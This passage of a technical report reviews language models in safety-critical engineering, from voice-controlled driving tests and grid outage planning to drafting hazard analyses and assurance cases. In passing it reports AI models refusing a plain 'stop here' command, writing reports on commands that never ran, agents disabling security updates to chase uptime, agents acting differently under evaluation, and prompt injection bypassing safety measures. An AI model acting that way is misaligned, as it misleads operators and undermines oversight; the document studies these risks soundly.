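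The argument fails at several points. A carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has no control over its training and little access to its design. The researchers found too many errors to support the claim about evaluation, and they could not say how a safety monitor for the model's intentions would work. ISO/PAS 8800 also suggests specifying values for the AI, which in practice can mean telling the model in plain text how to behave. The paper repeats another source's comparison of this to a fox guarding the henhouse. The APEXA tests support that concern, because written instructions alone let some unsafe motor commands through.

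To get evidence for the argument, Feakins and colleagues tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One program transcribes the driver's speech, a language model chooses an action, and a script sends it to the vehicle. In a test environment, the researchers gave each of four models 30 spoken commands, ten each for motorway driving, junctions and parking. They compared the models' choices with those of simple keyword rules.

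| Model | Choices that matched the keyword rules | Average response | Longest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 | 3.1 seconds | 4.5 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 | 17.5 seconds, excluding speech recognition | 105.1 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 | 3.7 seconds | 5.2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 | 1.8 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

Matching the keyword rules does not measure a model's accuracy, because the rules were sometimes odd. They responded to "Please speed up" by changing to the left lane, and so did all four models. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels 93 metres during a 3.1-second response time. That delay is too long for avoiding an obstacle but could be acceptable for choosing a parking space. Newer models may be faster, but a carmaker would also need a guaranteed maximum response time, which none of these tests could establish.

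In one test, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request, while the other three models stopped. In another, the speech program returned an empty transcript for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a change to the left lane. The system sometimes chose the expected action even when the transcript was useless. Gemini received "Wait until the opposite vehicle passes" as "you" and still chose to stop. It presumably based that choice on the instructions for that scenario, which would work only when the usual action was also the right one.

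Thirty commands cannot show how often such failures would occur on the road, and the researchers present them only as proof that the failures can occur. Several of the failures have conventional remedies. Ordinary code can reject an empty transcript, and a brake pedal works regardless of the model's output. TR 5469 describes a car with this kind of separation, in which a mission layer plans and drives and a protection layer can force a stop. A safety argument based on the protection layer would need to show that this layer can handle the model's worst commands, but not that the model always interprets the driver correctly.

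### When the model counts for a factor of one

A company can still use a language model in a plant under these standards. TR 5469 notes that some standards forbid AI in safety functions, but a model can do useful work outside those functions. The company cannot count that work as risk reduction, so another layer has to provide any risk reduction the company claims.

Suppose a reactor would overheat dangerously once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate a rupture once in 10,000 years, so it must reduce the risk a thousandfold. A language model that adjusts the cooling may well prevent most of the overheating, but without accepted evidence the company can't credit it with any risk reduction. The trip must therefore provide the full thousandfold reduction by failing on at most one demand in 1,000, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the company could credit the model with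 a tenfold reduction, a trip that failed on one demand in 100 would be enough.

The model can also mean that the trip has to be more reliable. If the model's mistakes cause one extra overheating event every 10 years, the trip faces twice as many demands and must fail on no more than one in 2,000. That requires SIL 3, which usually means more redundant equipment and more thorough testing. The company has to include these extra demands in its calculation, even though it can't subtract the ones the model prevents.

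Operating experience could correct this imbalance, but slowly. To show with 95 percent confidence that overheating now happens less often than once in 20 years, the company would need 60 years of operation without any overheating, or six years at ten similar plants. A conventional limit on the model's cooling commands would be a quicker way to justify a lower estimate of the demands the model causes.

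IEC 61511 lets a company credit an ordinary control function with up to a tenfold reduction in risk, which is below the range of SIL 1, if the function is independent of whatever started the accident. The company could not claim this credit for a model that adjusts the cooling if the model itself caused the overheating. It might be able to claim it for a second system that only monitored the temperature, but a simple alarm could do the same job and would need much less evidence to justify it.

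Adding a language model can even remove risk-reduction credit that a plant already has. Suppose a company gets its thousandfold risk reduction from an operator's response to an alarm, counted as a factor of 10, and an automatic trip, counted as a factor of 100. If it replaces the alarm display with a model's summary, the operator's response depends on the model, and the factor of 10 is no longer justified. The trip would have to become ten times as reliable to make up the difference. The company can avoid this by leaving the original alarm on its own panel, where it sounds regardless of what the model writes.

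## Language models in power grids and other infrastructure

Decisions in running a power grid take anywhere from milliseconds to months. Language models are too slow for the fastest ones, including most of those made by the grid's automatic protection systems. Grid operators have begun using language models for slower work, mainly planning maintenance and searching documents.

### Grid decisions by speed

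When a transmission line short-circuits, a protective relay detects the surge of current and opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. Some kinds of AI could help at this speed. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by the PES PSRC, an engineering committee on relays, lists neural networks as an emerging way to detect high-impedance faults. These faults, such as a broken wire lying on dry ground, draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect. A small network trained for that one task has little in common with a language model.

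Power grids have to correct frequency changes within seconds. North American grids run at 60 hertz (cycles per second), and when a large power station fails, the frequency drops because the remaining generators slow down. If it fell by 0.1 hertz per second, in five seconds it would reach 59.5 hertz, about the level at which many grids start disconnecting customers automatically. Governors on the generators respond within seconds, and a central computer then corrects their output every few seconds. In Feakins and colleagues' driving tests, one language model took up to 105 seconds to answer. Even a much faster model would add little, because frequency control is a quick calculation on a few numbers.

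Operators usually have minutes to relieve an overloaded line. In many North American markets, software recalculates every five minutes how much each generator should produce. Companies plan most maintenance days or months ahead.

| Decision | Time available | Possible role for a language model | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | About 0.1 seconds | Drafting relay settings in advance | Engineers and laboratory tests |
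| Correcting the frequency | Seconds | None in the loop | Not applicable |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Suggesting or proposing a switching action | A power flow calculation and the operator |
| Dispatching generators | About 5 minutes | Pointing out suspicious inputs to the market software | Conventional software and the operator |
| Planning outages | Days to months | Checking requests and finding conflicts | Simulations and several teams of engineers |

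Slower decisions are easier to check, but they aren't necessarily safer. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a gate let a dangerous command through because a model had read an old repair schedule. A mistake in an outage plan could reach the control room in the same way, weeks after somebody approved the plan.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance advising against using language models for safety decisions. The oil company BP, five technology companies and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the guidance.

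CISA and its partners wrote the guidance for companies that own or run critical infrastructure. Their statement about safety decisions appears under "Reliability" in a table of ten risks, and they give two reasons for it. AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself in an industrial setting. It can also hallucinate and give operators false information, which could lead to unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or a halt in production. The second reason also applies when AI only advises operators, although the agencies accept such advice as an ordinary use.

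Several other risks in the table support the same conclusion. A model may become less accurate as the plant changes, and engineers may be unable to work out why it made a mistake. False alarms can distract operators, and people who depend on the model may lose the skill to run the equipment without it. An attacker might also use prompt injection to get past safety measures.

The agencies cite no error rates or experiments, so their advice rests on judgement. Besides hallucination, they warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires, and that auditors may be unable to trace an AI's decisions. These two objections are closer to the integrity argument and would still apply to a much more accurate model, so greater accuracy alone would not make the advice obsolete.

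According to its disclaimer, the guidance is voluntary for companies and does not override existing law.

### Where the agencies expect language models

The agencies use the Purdue model, which sorts an industrial company's computers into levels according to how close they are to the equipment.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Uses of AI that the agencies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
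| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision, such as SCADA systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that spot early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including databases of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes; analysis of exported data |

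Predictive models, which estimate something specific such as when a bearing will fail, typically run at levels 0 to 3. The agencies expect language models to run at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the company's control network. The agencies are describing common practice and do not forbid running a language model at level 3.

One level 1 use, maintaining a known safe state, comes close to a safety function. The agencies warn about AI "such as" language models, so it is unclear whether the warning also covers a small predictive model in a local controller. Such a model is much easier to test against measurements than a language model is, which may be why the agencies list the use without comment.

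A Purdue level shows where a computer is in the network but not how much depends on its output. For example, an engineer might use a language model on an office computer at level 4 to prepare a maintenance plan. If the control room then relies on that plan, the model is inside the decision loop even though it runs far from the equipment.

### Access, oversight and fallback

The agencies prefer designs that push data from the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no standing access to that network. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfers through a holding area that the company audits. Under these designs, a model taken over by an attacker has no connection for sending commands to a breaker, but it could still give bad advice to an operator who can send them.

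The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of the safety risks and because the AI may respond too slowly. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the company's existing process for approving changes. They urge more caution when AI influences control directly, because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. If AI updates the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention.

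The agencies also recommend training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. They want companies to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings, ten of which show a real fault. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, operators get about 110 alerts, and only one in eleven is real. After a few weeks, they may stop taking the alerts seriously.

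The agencies recommend mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. They say companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before this happens, and that safety procedures should explain how to bypass or replace it. This resembles the fallback in a Simplex system, but the agencies do not ask for proof that the fallback can always take over in time.

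NSA (2025) recommends that companies adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The guidance gives the example of a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, cutting downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be more serious, but the example leaves it out, which shows how easily a business case can overlook the problems a system fails to predict.

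Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a company could acquire a model without any such assessment. The agencies advise companies to require suppliers to disclose AI features, to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and to keep the ability to switch those features off.

### Later advice on agents

On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced further guidance with five other agencies, covering AI agents built on language models. These agents can use software tools and carry out a series of actions without approval for each one. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It mainly covers office and business computing and refers readers to the December guidance for industrial equipment.

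The agencies recommend human approval before any high-impact action. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding this itself could classify a dangerous action as routine. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping works well for a maintenance request due next month, but not when a line is already overheating.

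The agencies warn that agents may follow their instructions too literally. In their example, an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. Similarly, an agent told to reduce the number of alarms at a grid company could raise the alarm limits if it had the ability to do so. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which would undermine any claim based on a count of failure-free tests.

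They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Kohli's panel of nine language models was worth only about two independent votes, so agreement among several agents may add little. A power flow calculation would be a better check on a switching action because it doesn't share the models' weaknesses.

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving rogue AI agents. According to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), these cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

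### Outage requests in California

The best-documented use of a language model in grid operations is a pilot at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid. Before a power company takes a line or generator out of service for maintenance, it sends CAISO a request. Later studies of the grid's reliability depend on this request, so engineers check it against other records and run simulations. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan compare this process to airport security, where staff must verify every entry and a single error can have serious consequences.

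CAISO tested Genie, a tool from the software company OATI that looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies which parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps. An operator can ask which maintenance could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow, and Genie answers with references to past requests and operating procedures. CAISO describes the suggestions as advisory and leaves the final decision to its operators.

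*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Genie was in daily use by mid-2026. Khuhro, who wrote it, is a senior vice president at the supplier, OATI, and the article describes a conference panel at which CAISO presented its results. CAISO also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, and receives more than 500 new generator requests and 200 new transmission requests a day in that role. Analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing a day's outages, or roughly three and a half minutes per request. Every night, Genie analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, or less than a second each. The reviewers see its report when they start work.

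These figures measure speed. Khuhro's article does not report how many faulty requests Genie caught, how many it missed or how many hours the analysts saved. The misses matter most, because a reviewer has less reason to look closely at a request that Genie did not flag. If 2 percent of 700 daily requests contained a serious error, there would be 14 such requests a day. If Genie missed 1 percent of those, the reviewer alone would have to catch about one a week.

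CAISO could measure the miss rate by planting errors in copies of old requests. If Genie flagged 299 varied errors without missing any, CAISO could claim with 95 percent confidence that Genie misses fewer than one in 100 errors of those kinds. When asked about missed events, the panellists recommended comparing AI with classical methods for each use and region, and keeping people as a second line of defence. How much defence people provide depends on how they review the requests. An analyst who checks a request before opening Genie's report is more independent than one who starts from the report.

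OATI divided Genie into several agents with narrow tasks, such as extracting keywords from outage reports. It did this to validate each task precisely and help prevent hallucinations, and it planned to test the agents together later, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. Narrow tasks are easier to specify and test, but errors accumulate when agents work in sequence. If three agents in a row each handle 99 percent of requests correctly and err independently, the chain handles about 97 percent correctly.

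A language model's errors in outage planning are relatively easy to catch in time, because some requests enter the process 90 to 120 days ahead and several teams have a chance to notice a mistake. But one of Genie's agents works much closer to real time, continuously monitoring critical outages and alerting staff when changing conditions threaten reliability. If operators come to rely on those alerts, they may assume nothing is wrong when they don't receive one. CAISO would then need conventional alarms that don't depend on the agent.

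### Assistants for the control room

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from the US laboratory formerly known as the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes a control-room assistant called eGridGPT. It combines language models with simulations on a digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the real grid, and gives recommendations to the operator. Its intended uses include studying 1,000 outage scenarios in half an hour and helping with 1,000 alarms an hour. The slides do not report its accuracy.

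An operator facing 1,000 alarms an hour gets one every 3.6 seconds and cannot read each one carefully, which is part of the case for using a model. A model's summary is therefore better compared with the work of a hurried operator, or of conventional software that sorts alarms by priority, than with a careful reading of every alarm. The conventional software can also keep every high-priority alarm on the screen whatever the model writes, so that the model only helps with the rest.

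Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has a similar design, in which agents use conventional software for the physics. Khuhro reports that the laboratory observed language models to have a good deal of general knowledge about power systems but limited knowledge of formal grid models. They refer to types of data that don't exist, and sometimes they don't follow instructions about which query language to use. PNNL's agents look for overloaded lines and voltage problems, identify possible paths for the power, and check the generators' settings and limits. They then use conventional software to test whether the grid would survive further failures after the recommended action.

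This final simulation is a reliable check only if it always runs, regardless of what the model does. If the model can skip it or describes the result in its own words, an operator may receive an unchecked recommendation. In the APEXA tests, models wrote complete reports about commands that had never run. Ordinary software should therefore start the simulation and show the result directly to the operator.

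PNNL also warns that out-of-date information can lead to invalid answers and possibly cascading failures. This complicates the advice to push data out of the control network. If a company exports its measurements every five minutes, a breaker that opened just after the last export will still be listed as closed in the model's data. One solution is to give the model exported data but run the final check inside the control network, using current measurements.

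The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation that works with utilities, distinguishes automating reports and studies from supporting operators' decisions. Its plan for future control rooms keeps a human in the loop and preserves manual control. EPRI is also studying whether companies can safely use AI with operational data and alarms, including by running downloadable models on their own computers. Running a model locally would protect confidential data and let a company control when the model's version changes, but the model's summaries could still omit information.

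### Document search at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants keep very large collections of procedures, drawings and maintenance records. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI tool from the company Atomic Canyon to search its documents. The tool at most summarises the documents it finds, and staff decide what to do with them. Searching documents requires no connection to the reactor's controls.

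An engineer can check a language model's search results more easily than its summaries, because the engineer can open the original documents. But the engineer cannot easily tell whether the search missed something. If it returns a valve procedure but not last month's amendment, the engineer may make a mistake despite following the old version correctly. A conventional document system can reduce this risk by showing the current revision number and linking every amendment, so that the language model only has to find the right procedure.

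The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described four levels of AI autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI. At the first level, AI provides insight to a person who decides, and at the second, it works more closely with that person. At the third, AI makes decisions under human supervision, and at the fourth, it makes them without human intervention. The Commission expected that higher levels might need closer regulatory scrutiny. Document search fits the first level. Like the first axis in the FDA's discussion paper, this scale measures independence but not the harm an error could do, so searching for a canteen menu and searching for an emergency procedure would get the same level.

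### Rules for grid operators

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the grid. Its rules require certified operators in real-time reliability posts, and transmission operators must ensure that the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. An operator may consult a language model, but a company cannot fill a certified operator's post with one. NERC's cybersecurity standards restrict connections to control-room systems. PNNL pointed to demonstrations of cloud-based control-room applications that comply with these standards, and OATI says its own data centres do. Compliance protects a system against intrusion but is not evidence that a model's advice is correct.

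The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is intended to be a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The high-risk duties for these uses start in December 2027.

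The Act's introductory text describes such components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. It excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

A language model that filters alarms would probably count as a safety component if the operator's response is what prevents an accident. A model that advises on outage planning is harder to classify, because its errors endanger the grid only through later decisions. A model that controls generators meets the definition in the Act itself, because its failure could endanger people. The narrower description in the introductory text might seem to exclude it, since the grid needs generator control to function, but that text cannot override the definition.

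### Whether adoption is outrunning safeguards

In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than anyone can manage the risks. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They also point out that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cybersecurity problems that they still have. They want safeguards now, before changes become too expensive.

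Grid operators and suppliers respond that the work is becoming too much for their staff to handle. At the panel, EPRI described operators who face more data and more possible scenarios, often with less experience of unusual conditions. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine-learning decision support can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, was more cautious in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It saw enormous potential but did not expect to realise it quickly.

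These positions are partly about different technologies. Pendleton and colleagues discuss AI in general, which includes forecasting models. The documented language models in grid operations make recommendations that a person can still reject. CAISO's experience is therefore poor evidence that language models already control the grid, but it shows how an advisory tool can become hard to remove. Forty hours of review a day is the work of about five full-time analysts. If CAISO moved those analysts to other jobs, it could still switch Genie off but would no longer have enough people to do the reviews.

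Evidence on safeguards supports the Carnegie argument, though much of it comes from interested parties. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterward. If that is right, they could not investigate an accident properly or measure how often the system fails. The December guidance recommends logging an AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity separate from any human user's, which would address much of this problem. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has been auditing utilities' use of AI and cites a risk in their "growing dependency". *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving their security monitoring.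 Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems.

In a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites the result from a report by an industry coalition that campaigns for better security. The result suggests that manual control is a weak fallback for many companies, and that they should keep their conventional automation running alongside any AI they add. However, the survey was not about the failure of language models, and losing an outage-planning tool would be much less disruptive than losing a control system. Companies can test their fallback by switching the AI off for several days at a quiet time of year and checking whether the staff can keep up.

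## Language models in the engineering of safety systems

Grid companies and device makers can also use a language model before a system goes into service, to draft its hazard analysis, requirements, code, tests or assurance case. Any error that engineers overlook becomes part of the system and stays there until somebody finds it, even though this looks like the safest role because the model does not run in the finished system.

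### How a drafting error reaches the process

Suppose a grid company wants a gate that rejects any switching action that would overload line B. The line can carry 100 MW in winter but only 85 MW on a hot, still day, because warm air cools it less. A language model drafts the gate's requirements from an equipment list and sets the limit at 100 MW all year. A programmer implements that limit correctly. The model then drafts the tests from the same requirements, so the tests also use the 100 MW limit, and the gate passes them all. On a hot, still afternoon, the gate accepts an action that puts 95 MW on line B, which is 10 MW more than the line can carry in that weather.

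Every verification step succeeded. Only validation could have caught the mistake, for instance by having an engineer who knew the line compare the limit with the line's summer rating. If the fallback takes its limit from the same document, it will not act either.

A hazard missing from an analysis is harder to find than a wrong number. An insulin pump detects a blocked tube by the rise in pressure, but at a low flow rate the pressure rises slowly and the alarm may come hours late. If the hazard analysis leaves this out, nobody writes a requirement limiting the delay or tests for it. The assurance case can then correctly show that the company has controlled every hazard on its list, even though the list omits the late alarm.

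A model's error can also cause a later check to be skipped. American nuclear plants must assess each modification against federal criteria to decide whether it needs a licence amendment. This assessment takes extensive documentation and analysis, and Idaho National Laboratory (2025) is investigating whether language models can speed it up by interpreting a plant's technical specifications. If a model wrongly concludes that a change needs an amendment, the plant wastes time and money, but if it wrongly concludes that no amendment is needed and the staff agree, the plant makes the change without the regulator's prior approval.

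### Tool classes T1 to T3

IEC 61508 puts the software tools that engineers use during development into three classes, according to what an error in the tool could do to the finished software:

- **T1:** the tool's output cannot contribute to the executable code or its data, even indirectly. A text editor is an example.
- **T2:** the tool helps to test or verify the software. It can fail to reveal a fault but cannot introduce one. An example is a program that measures how much of the code the tests have run.
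- **T3:** the tool's output can contribute to the executable code or its data, directly or indirectly. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, is an example.

A language model's class therefore depends on the task.

| Task | How a model's error gets through | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the spelling in a report | It should not affect the software | T1 |
| Writing tests or looking for faults in code | A fault stays hidden | T2 |
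| Writing code or setting a gate's limits | The error becomes part of the product | T3 |
| Drafting hazard analyses or requirements | Engineers build the wrong protection, or none | T1 by the standard's examples, T3 by its definition |
| Drafting or reviewing an assurance case | An assessor accepts a weak argument | Unclear; the effect resembles T2 |

The fourth row is hard to classify because the standard's examples of T1 include tools that support requirements and design without generating code. Those examples date from 2010, when such tools stored and organised what engineers typed. A language model writes the requirement itself, and a wrong limit in a requirement can end up in the gate's data, so T3 is the safer classification.

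For T2 and T3 tools, a company must have documentation of how the tool behaves, and must assess how far its engineers rely on the tool and how it could fail. For T3 tools, it also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its documentation. A compiler's maker can supply that evidence with a large suite of test programs, but nobody can supply it for a language model's open-ended drafting. Where the evidence is missing, the standard allows the company to control the tool's faults by other means. For a language model, this means checking the output as thoroughly as if its origin were unknown.

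This works fairly well for code, which engineers can verify no matter who wrote it, as long as the tests aren't based on the same model's interpretation of the requirement. A list of hazards can't be checked in a comparable way, because nobody has the complete list to compare it with. *Culture Clashes* accounts for this difference by classifying engineering uses according to how observable the model's output is, as well as the model's autonomy and the output's impact.

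A tool is also difficult to validate if it gives different answers to the same question. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested for this in 14 commercial deployments, each a particular model accessed through a particular supplier's service. The task was to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement and to quote the evidence. Each deployment received 70 requests, each sent in identical form five times on each of two days. In 12 of the 14 deployments, the verdict on at least one request changed.

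One requirement was for at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. An engineer who ran the check once would not see this variation. When the model was run through its maker's own service, its verdict changed within one day on 11 of the 70 requests, and the passages it cited changed on 23.

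Suzuki's company built a system around a downloadable model that returned identical output every time on the same hardware and settings. On a different type of processor, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. The study did not measure how many verdicts were correct, but repeatable output lets a company see exactly which verdicts change when it updates the tool.

### Models that analyse machinery risks

The European system for machinery safety is a good test of language models because much of it follows fixed rules. Under the standard ISO 13849-1, engineers make three judgements about a hazard, which together determine the performance level the protection needs, from a (lowest) to e (highest).

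| Injury and exposure | A person can avoid the harm | A person can scarcely avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Slight injury, rare exposure | a | b |
| Slight injury, frequent exposure | b | c |
| Serious injury, rare exposure | c | d |
| Serious injury, frequent exposure | d | e |

A weaving machine that restarts while someone is clearing a fault can crush their fingers. The injury is serious, exposure is rare and escape is almost impossible, so the protection must meet level d. If a language model classified the injury as slight, the required level would fall to b, and the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures would rise tenfold.

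In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had the free version of ChatGPT analyse this machine, a motorised gate, a driverless transport vehicle and a printing press. Experts compared the results with the performance levels in a published reference report, told ChatGPT what was wrong and repeated this until the answers matched, which took at most two rounds for each machine. On average, the experts rated the results 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.95 for time efficiency. ChatGPT also suggested some scenarios that were not in the reference.

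The complete agreement is weak evidence of ChatGPT's ability, because the procedure ended only when the answers agreed. An expert who already knows that the answer is d can cue ChatGPT to give it. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, relied on a similar cue, watching its questioner for the sign to stop. When the machine is new, the expert has no answer sheet and must notice any error unaided.

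Iyenghar's second study, *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025), avoids this problem by scoring answers without feedback. The study tested six models on two sets of 100 hazard descriptions, with five runs for each of six ways of writing the instructions. The first set used the standard's vocabulary. For the second, a safety engineer described hazards the way people do at work, for example as "repetitive short stops near a moving transmission".

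When the instructions included the standard's rules, all six models got at least 92 percent of the first set right and found every level e hazard. Without the rules, o3-mini got 45 percent right. When the models were told to reason step by step without the rules, accuracy ranged from 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99 percent for GPT-5 mini. On the engineer's descriptions, several models scored only 55 to 60 percent without the rules, and supplying them restored most of the accuracy. With similar past cases added to the rules, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini stayed above 95 percent, but DeepSeek Reasoner scored only about 72 percent.

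So a company that uses a model for this task should give it the rules. A better design would have the model make only the three judgements and use ordinary code to look up the level. The table has only eight cells, so a few lines of code can do this without error, and an engineer could check each judgement separately.

Both studies leave mostly open the more important question of whether language models can find hazards. In the second, every request already described a hazard, so the models only had to grade it. Finding hazards is harder to score. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out two kinds of hazard analysis on their own, including system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers list the commands in a system and ask when each would be dangerous if given, withheld or given at the wrong time.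 Both models' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. Iyenghar cites a more favourable study of car braking systems, in which ChatGPT did poorly with simple instructions but identified hazards about as well as human experts when it had specialised instructions and human oversight.

In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Seldon (2025) compared models with experienced engineers on the early stages of a project. Both used descriptions of real systems to produce hazard analyses, safety goals and safety requirements, which Seldon assessed for relevance, completeness and compliance with safety principles. Seldon concludes that models can improve documentation, traceability and the transfer of knowledge but should not replace the engineers. This comparison is closer to real work than grading hazards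 that someone else found, but it cannot reveal a hazard that both the engineers and the model overlooked.

### NASA's examination of model-written arguments

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (March 2025), Graydon and Lehman of NASA's Langley Research Center found 14 works that proposed using language models on assurance arguments. Seven proposed that models write arguments or parts of them, and six that models suggest defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail. Four proposed translating arguments into a formal notation for further analysis.

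Only eight of the 14 works described any test of whether the idea was effective. Graydon and Lehman found three kinds of test, none of which settles the question:

- **Quizzes.** Four works asked models about the notation for assurance cases, for example whether one claim can have several supporting claims. The answers are in manuals online, and someone can know the notation perfectly and still argue badly.
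- **Comparisons with human work.** Six works checked whether models could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters for 58 statements about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.
- **Comparisons between models or instructions.** These show which does best but not whether the best is good enough.

The human examples came from papers older than the models' training data, so the models may have been repeating what they had seen. The examples were also small and academic, and nobody had shown that they were good to copy. Certifying an aircraft involves a great deal that such examples leave out. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability generalises to full safety arguments in any field.

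Language models have improved a lot since those tests, so the scores are out of date. The objections still apply, because even full marks on the same quiz would not show whether a model can argue that an aircraft is safe. A later test by the German Aerospace Center has similar limits. In DLR (2025), people divided an autonomous vehicle into subsystems and a model wrote a safety case for each. The safety cases corresponded well to the safety analysis the model was given, but any hazard missing from that analysis would have been missing from them too. The report also cautions that the testing was narrow.

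Graydon and Lehman also consider fluent text itself a danger. They borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" as speech or writing produced without regard for whether it is true. Their example is Google's AI summary for a search about safety cases for PES, presumably programmable electronic systems. The summary described claims, evidence and argument reasonably well, but confused PES with personal protective equipment and discussed masks and gloves. In *LLMs Are BS*, Lehman describes models as blending true and false statements into "a seamless tapestry".

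Any engineer would notice the gloves, but an error that fits its surroundings is easier to miss and therefore more dangerous. When people write about something they have not understood, the text often becomes vague, and an experienced assessor knows to ask questions there. A model can write equally smoothly whether the evidence is strong, weak or missing, so the assessor loses that clue. This concern does not depend on accepting Frankfurt's label for what models do.

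A model's fluent writing can also affect the people who build the system. An engineer who struggles to explain why an alarm will sound in time may realise that nobody has tested the alarm at low flow. If a model supplies a plausible paragraph instead, the company may never run the test. Graydon and Lehman argue that thinking is the hard part of writing an assurance argument and that nobody can automate it away. They worry that automation would make this thinking harder to do well and more tempting to skip. They present this concern as a reason to run experiments on how well people supervise such tools, not as a measured result.

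### Models that review assurance cases

Reviewing an argument seems safer than writing one, because a reviewer's false alarm only wastes time. In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), four models reviewed four published assurance cases, including one for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The models applied four criteria, such as whether the argument was understandable and whether anything defeated it. With three styles of instruction and five runs of each, this produced 960 reviews.

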